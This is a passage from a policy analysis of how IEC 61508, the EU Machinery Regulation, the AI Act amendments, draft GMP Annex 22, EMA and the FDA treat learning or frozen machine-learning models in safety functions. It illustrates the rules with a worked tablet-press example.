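In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advise that AI such as large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there, and that operators need ways to keep the plant safe when the AI fails. The guidance is not binding, and it leaves open how to treat a small network trained for a single task. It also covers deliberate attacks, which failure statistics leave out. An attacker looks for inputs that a model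 gets wrong, so a network that fails on one runaway in a thousand at random may fail every time someone has tampered with its sensor readings. The third edition of IEC 61508 requires the hazard analysis to consider malicious actions but leaves most security requirements to other standards.

### Learning in operation and the modification procedure

Supporters of learned safety functions still have to deal with models that change after approval. IEC 61508 requires people to assess a modification before they install it, but a model that learns in operation changes before anyone can examine the result. If it updates every five minutes, it goes through 288 versions a day, and the validation report no longer describes the version in use.

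More computing power would solve only part of this problem. If each simulated runaway takes ten minutes, the 299 tests for a SIL 2 claim take about 50 hours on one computer, but less than an hour on 100. The hazard analysis and the assessment take people much longer, and an assessor could not properly assess 288 versions a day. The new edition of the standard also adds requirements on how independent the assurance work has to be.

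The assessor could instead approve the learning procedure once, along with limits on what it may change. Adaptive control has proofs that a control loop stays stable as the controller adapts, but these do not show that a safety trip will detect every runaway. In TR 5469's example classification, learning during operation is possible only at level D, where the safety function does not depend on the result.

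Freezing the model also has a drawback, because the plant keeps changing and the model's inputs may stop resembling its training data. TR 5469 therefore recommends monitoring for this drift and planning the update procedure from the earliest stages of design. Offline retraining fits the modification procedure, since engineers can freeze each new version, repeat the tests and submit it for assessment before installing it.

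## European rules for learning machinery and for medicine production

Two sets of European rules cover production equipment that learns. The Machinery Regulation, which protects people near a machine, allows a safety function to keep learning if an outside body assesses it first. To protect patients, draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) would bar models that keep learning from critical steps in medicine production. A tablet press would have to comply with both.

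### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. An early summary, the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), gives the date as 14 January, which a correction to the law later changed. The regulation mainly covers powered assemblies with at least one moving part, such as a tablet press or a robot arm. Research machinery is exempt only if it is specially designed for temporary use in a laboratory, so a robot permanently installed in a self-driving laboratory may well be covered. Companies that build machines for their own use have the same duties as those that sell them.

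Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for six categories they need a notified body, an independent organization authorized to carry out such assessments. One of the two categories that concern learning is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The other is machines with such systems built in, unless the system was sold separately and has already passed its own assessment.

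A controller that learns to save energy does not need assessment by a notified body if separate guards and interlocks protect people, because it then performs no safety function. If a machine contains a learning safety system, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years. A model retrained every day, like the one in the BCOOLER cooling trials, would go through about 1,800 versions in that time. The certificate would be of little use unless the assessment covered the learning procedure and its limits as well as the first version.

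Annex III of the regulation contains requirements for control systems, and several of them apply to learning systems even if they perform no safety function:

- The risk assessment has to include hazards that could arise later as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
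- The machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The ban on hazardous changes is strict, but the manufacturer determines in its risk assessment which changes could be hazardous. Nobody can list all the changes that training might produce in a large neural network, so the manufacturer can meet the requirement much more easily if fixed limits outside the network restrict its commands.

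Annex III also requires the machine to log interventions and new versions of its safety software, and the log must cover the five years after each upload. Software that performs a safety function must also record data on its safety-related decisions, but these data have to be kept for only a year. Eighteen months after a near miss, an investigator could find out which version had been running but might have no data on its decisions. The records exist only to show national authorities, on request, that the machine complies, so they will do little to fill the gap in public accident data.

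Some of the requirements address the problems Bainbridge described. Designers must avoid monitoring tasks that require long concentration. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also give operators an understandable explanation of what it is about to do and why. That explanation can be wrong, as with the language-model agent at the microscope.

Under the regulation, a change made after the sale, such as retraining, is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it and it adds a hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must have the affected parts reassessed. The original assessment still covers retraining that the manufacturer planned. An owner who retrains a safety model without the manufacturer's involvement may take on the manufacturer's duties.

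### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A model that keeps learning in service clearly has it, but developers freeze most models before installation. Manufacturers, testing firms and unions disagree about how clear the law is on frozen models.

The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which explain the law's purpose but do not bind like its articles, can be read either way on whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving. According to them, third-party assessment should not apply to software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model meets the first condition because it can no longer learn. It arguably fails the second because its behaviour comes from training data, not a programmer's instructions. However, a model that does not qualify for the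 exemption is not necessarily self-evolving.

The recitals also cite dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons why learning safety systems need outside assessment. At least two of these reasons also apply to a frozen network, which depends on its training data and is as hard to interpret as one that is still learning.

*Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), from the testing company Intertek, takes the broad view that a system counts if its behaviour came from learning, regardless of when the learning happened. Under this reading, even a reinforcement-learning controller frozen before installation would count, and a learned trip rule as simple as the heated tank's would need assessment by a notified body. Intertek sells such assessments, and it does not name the experts whose interpretations it relies on.

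DGUV Test, the testing and certification system of Germany's statutory accident insurers, distinguishes systems that stop learning, and then always behave the same way, from systems that keep learning. Its principle that continuous learning must not have a dangerous effect on safety functions applies only to systems that keep learning. The distinction is technical, not an interpretation of the regulation, but it fits the narrow reading.

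In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), four industry associations complained that the meaning of the two categories was unclear. They asked for the provisions to be delayed until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide to the regulation had clarified that meaning. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that the text was clear enough and that waiting for the guide could postpone assessments indefinitely. It added that notified bodies can be accredited without harmonized standards, for example by demonstrating their methods on test models. In early 2026, the associations dropped the demand about AI without giving a reason, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*.

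The guide has not yet settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. Even a finished chapter would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations, as the Commission says in the minutes of the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

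The wording supports the narrow reading, since a frozen model does not evolve, but the reasons given in the recitals support the broad one. Until the guide or a court ruling settles the question, a manufacturer with a frozen safety model would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body. An unnecessary assessment takes time and money, but authorities could order a machine off the market if it lacks a required one.

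The dispute affects few machines at present. A standards representative told the same expert group that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems. Beckers (2025) explains in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* that a rigorous safety case for AI is currently difficult, partly because the tests are complex. He recommends starting with assistance functions that make no formal contribution to risk reduction, similar to a learned network that can only add shutdowns to those of a conventional trip system.

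### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own high-risk category, which includes any AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs third-party assessment. Machinery makers originally faced the Act's full requirements for such systems on top of the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so that only a few of the Act's articles still apply to it directly. The Commission must now add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The reporting duty could eventually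 make accidents involving learned controllers easier to find.

EUROGIP, a French organization that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers should in principle no longer need two separate assessments. It adds that how well the new arrangement works will depend on what the Commission writes. The new requirements could take about 18 months from January 2027 to apply, and until then learning machines have to meet only the regulation's existing requirements. No harmonized standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation were available in August 2026, but manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime.

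The amendments also clarify when an optimizer is a safety component. A component qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system meant solely to optimize performance can qualify only in the second way. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating to save energy is not a safety component, because its failure would only cause discomfort or higher bills.

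This test resembles the classification in TR 5469, where an optimizer outside the safety system can still affect safety. Learning machinery that needs a notified body is a narrower category, because the learned system must itself ensure a safety function. A dangerous optimizer in a machine that otherwise needs no notified body would therefore probably not require outside assessment or fall into the high-risk category.

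The amendments moved only machinery off the AI Act's original list. Pressure equipment is still on it, so a safety component that uses machine learning in a closed pressure vessel could have to meet the Act's full requirements from 2 August 2028.

### What draft Annex 22 demands

The Commission published draft Annex 22 for consultation in July 2025. It covers trained models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static, deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. Models that keep learning, generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications. In less critical work, a qualified person has to make sure that a language model's output is suitable.

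The draft describes a test for the models it allows, which the manufacturer plans before seeing the results. An expert in the process defines what the model is for and which inputs it will receive, including rare variations. The same expert sets the acceptance criteria, which must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well its operators do the job now.

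This can require a lot of data. Suppose 0.5% of the tablets that operators make on a press fall outside the permitted hardness range. To show with 95% confidence that a model does no worse, the company needs 598 independent test tablets without a failure. The draft also calls for test data that cover relevant subgroups. If powder from three suppliers behaves differently and the company wants the same assurance for each, it needs 598 tablets per supplier, or 1,794 in total. Tablets from one batch resemble each other, so taking all of them from a few batches would not be enough.

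The test data have to be independent of the data used to develop the model. Under the draft, staff who have seen the test data should not train the same model, or should do so only alongside a colleague who has not seen them. Otherwise, developers could unintentionally adjust the model to the test. The correct answers also need careful verification, for example by several experts or a laboratory test, a rule that would have benefited the A-Lab's software.

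The draft also calls for recording which features led to a decision during testing, so that experts can judge whether the model relies on sensible ones. A classifier should log its confidence score and may have to return "undecided" when the score is low.

Once the model is in use, it comes under change control together with the equipment and the process around it. If someone replaces a camera or changes the powder, the company has to assess whether the model needs retesting and justify any decision not to retest it. The company also has to monitor the model's performance, which can deteriorate because of a change as simple as different lighting, and whether the inputs still lie within the range the model was tested on. Monitoring the inputs can give an earlier warning, because they can drift before anyone has measured a bad product.

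The draft therefore still allows offline retraining under change control, which ENEOS Materials apparently uses for its distillation controller.

### A tablet press under both sets of rules

A tablet press fills powder into a mould and compresses it between two punches. If the force is too low, the tablet crumbles, and if it is too high, the tablet may dissolve too slowly in the patient's body. Suppose that tablets must have a hardness between 70 and 90 newtons (N), and that a trained model has learned

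hardness in N = 8 × force in kilonewtons (kN)

It sets the force to 10 kN to reach the target of 80 N. The press also has guards, interlocks and a fixed overload stop that do not depend on the model.

The two sets of rules treat the model very differently, depending on what it does:

| Use of the model | Machinery Regulation | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the force, frozen | No notified body needed | Allowed after testing |
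| Sets the force, keeps learning | No notified body needed, but the risk assessment must cover the learning | Should not be used |
| Performs the overload stop, frozen | Disputed | Applies only if the stop directly affects the medicine or its data |
| Performs the overload stop, keeps learning | Notified body needed | Applies only if the stop directly affects the medicine or its data |

A learning force controller would therefore be legal as machinery but unacceptable for making the medicine. The difference is reasonable because the overload stop protects the operator whatever force the model sets, but nothing similar protects the patient unless the company tests the tablets.

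The main argument for freezing the model is that its test stays valid. A learning version would need a new test after every update. The main obstacle to testing daily is that one day's production cannot include every supplier, humidity level and state of wear, so the test would provide little evidence about unusual conditions. The number of tablets is a smaller problem, since 598 hardness tests at 20 seconds each take a little over three hours.

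Freezing the model can also make a faulty instrument easier to notice. If the hardness tester starts to read 15% low, a frozen model keeps the force at 10 kN. The tablets still have a hardness of 80 N, but the tester shows 68 N, which is below the limit, so someone investigates. A learning model would adjust as if the powder had become harder to compress, raising the force until the tester showed 80 N. The real hardness would then be 94 N, which is above the limit, but the records would show no problem.

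The argument against freezing the model is that the press keeps changing. If wear reduces tablet hardness by 0.1 N per kN of force each week, hardness under the frozen model falls to 70 N after ten weeks. A company that starts to retrain when the average falls to 75 N has five weeks to train, test and approve a new version. If approval takes longer, operators have to set the force by hand. A learning model would avoid the loss of hardness by gradually raising the force, to 11.4 kN after ten weeks.

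An ordinary feedback loop can provide much of this benefit without learning. Suppose the model stays frozen and a fixed rule corrects the force it sets according to recent hardness readings, but only between 9 and 11 kN. With the worn press, the correction reaches its limit after about seven weeks, which alerts the staff, and the tablets stay in range for about 16 weeks instead of ten. With the faulty tester, the force stops at 11 kN. The real hardness is then 88 N, still within range, and the tester shows 75 N instead of 80, a sign that something is wrong.

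Whether such a loop counts as static under the draft may depend on how it works. A fixed correction rule always responds the same way to the same series of readings, so it should qualify. A rule that updates the model's factor of 8 would do nearly the same job on this press, but it would adapt the model during use. An inspector could check the adaptation of one factor within tight limits about as easily as the fixed correction, so a blanket ban seems stricter than the risk requires. The ban is much easier to justify for a large network with thousands of changing parameters.

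### EMA's reconsideration

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has reopened the question of whether to allow generative AI and language models in medicine production. Responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing them, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*. The agency invited experts to a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was to be broadcast publicly, and the second was for closed discussion in the drafting group, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

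EMA asked the experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models and what validation should mean for the adaptive ones. It was particularly concerned about high-risk uses in which a defect is hard to detect but could seriously affect a patient. The tablet press with the faulty tester is an example, because the tablets look normal and the readings are on target.

Many of the questions concerned guardrails, the controls that prevent or catch a model's errors. EMA asked how guardrails remain effective when the model changes through updates, retraining or drift, what evidence would justify relying on them, and how much human oversight a company still needs with guardrails in place.

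On the tablet press, a fixed range of 9 to 11 kN limits the force however the model changes, whereas the company has to retest a guardrail based on the model's own confidence after each update. But the results of the fixed range depend on the condition of the press. When the press is new, every force in the range produces acceptable tablets, with a hardness from 72 to 88 N. After ten weeks of wear, 9 kN would produce a hardness of only 63 N. The company therefore has to recheck the range as the equipment ages, even if nobody changes the model.

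EMA also asked whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough, and whether the effort could become so large that a company should not use the model at all. Other questions dealt with guardrails hosted in a supplier's cloud. Such guardrails raise the same change-control problem as a language model that its supplier can update.

When EMA announced the workshop, it expected the event to produce a report and was still considering the consultation results. The questions show that the agency is willing to reconsider the exclusion but do not commit it to a change. A manufacturer planning a new controller now would be safer with a frozen model, perhaps with a fixed and limited correction, than with one that depends on the exclusion being lifted.

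### The FDA's approach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not proposed a similar ban on learning models. Its January 2025 draft guidance covers AI that supports regulatory decisions about medicines, including decisions about manufacturing quality, and asks companies to justify each use separately. A company defines the question the model helps to answer and the model's exact role, then rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company needs more evidence for higher-risk uses.

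In one FDA example, a model checks how full every vial of an injectable medicine is. The company also measures the volume in a sample of vials before release, so the release decision does not depend on the model alone. By the same reasoning, a learning controller on a tablet press would be easier to defend if a laboratory independently tested the hardness and dissolution of each batch. The laboratory would have to use a different hardness tester from the one whose readings train the controller.

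In its draft, the FDA acknowledges that some models can change themselves, and it expects companies to monitor performance and plan maintenance for as long as a model is in use. In a 2023 discussion paper on AI in drug manufacturing, the agency had already asked industry for views on models that keep learning, which it saw as a challenge for oversight. The American approach could allow a well-limited adaptive controller that draft Annex 22 would exclude, but companies know less in advance about what evidence the FDA will accept. If the European exclusion stays, a company that makes the same tablets for both markets on one press would have to freeze the controller anyway.
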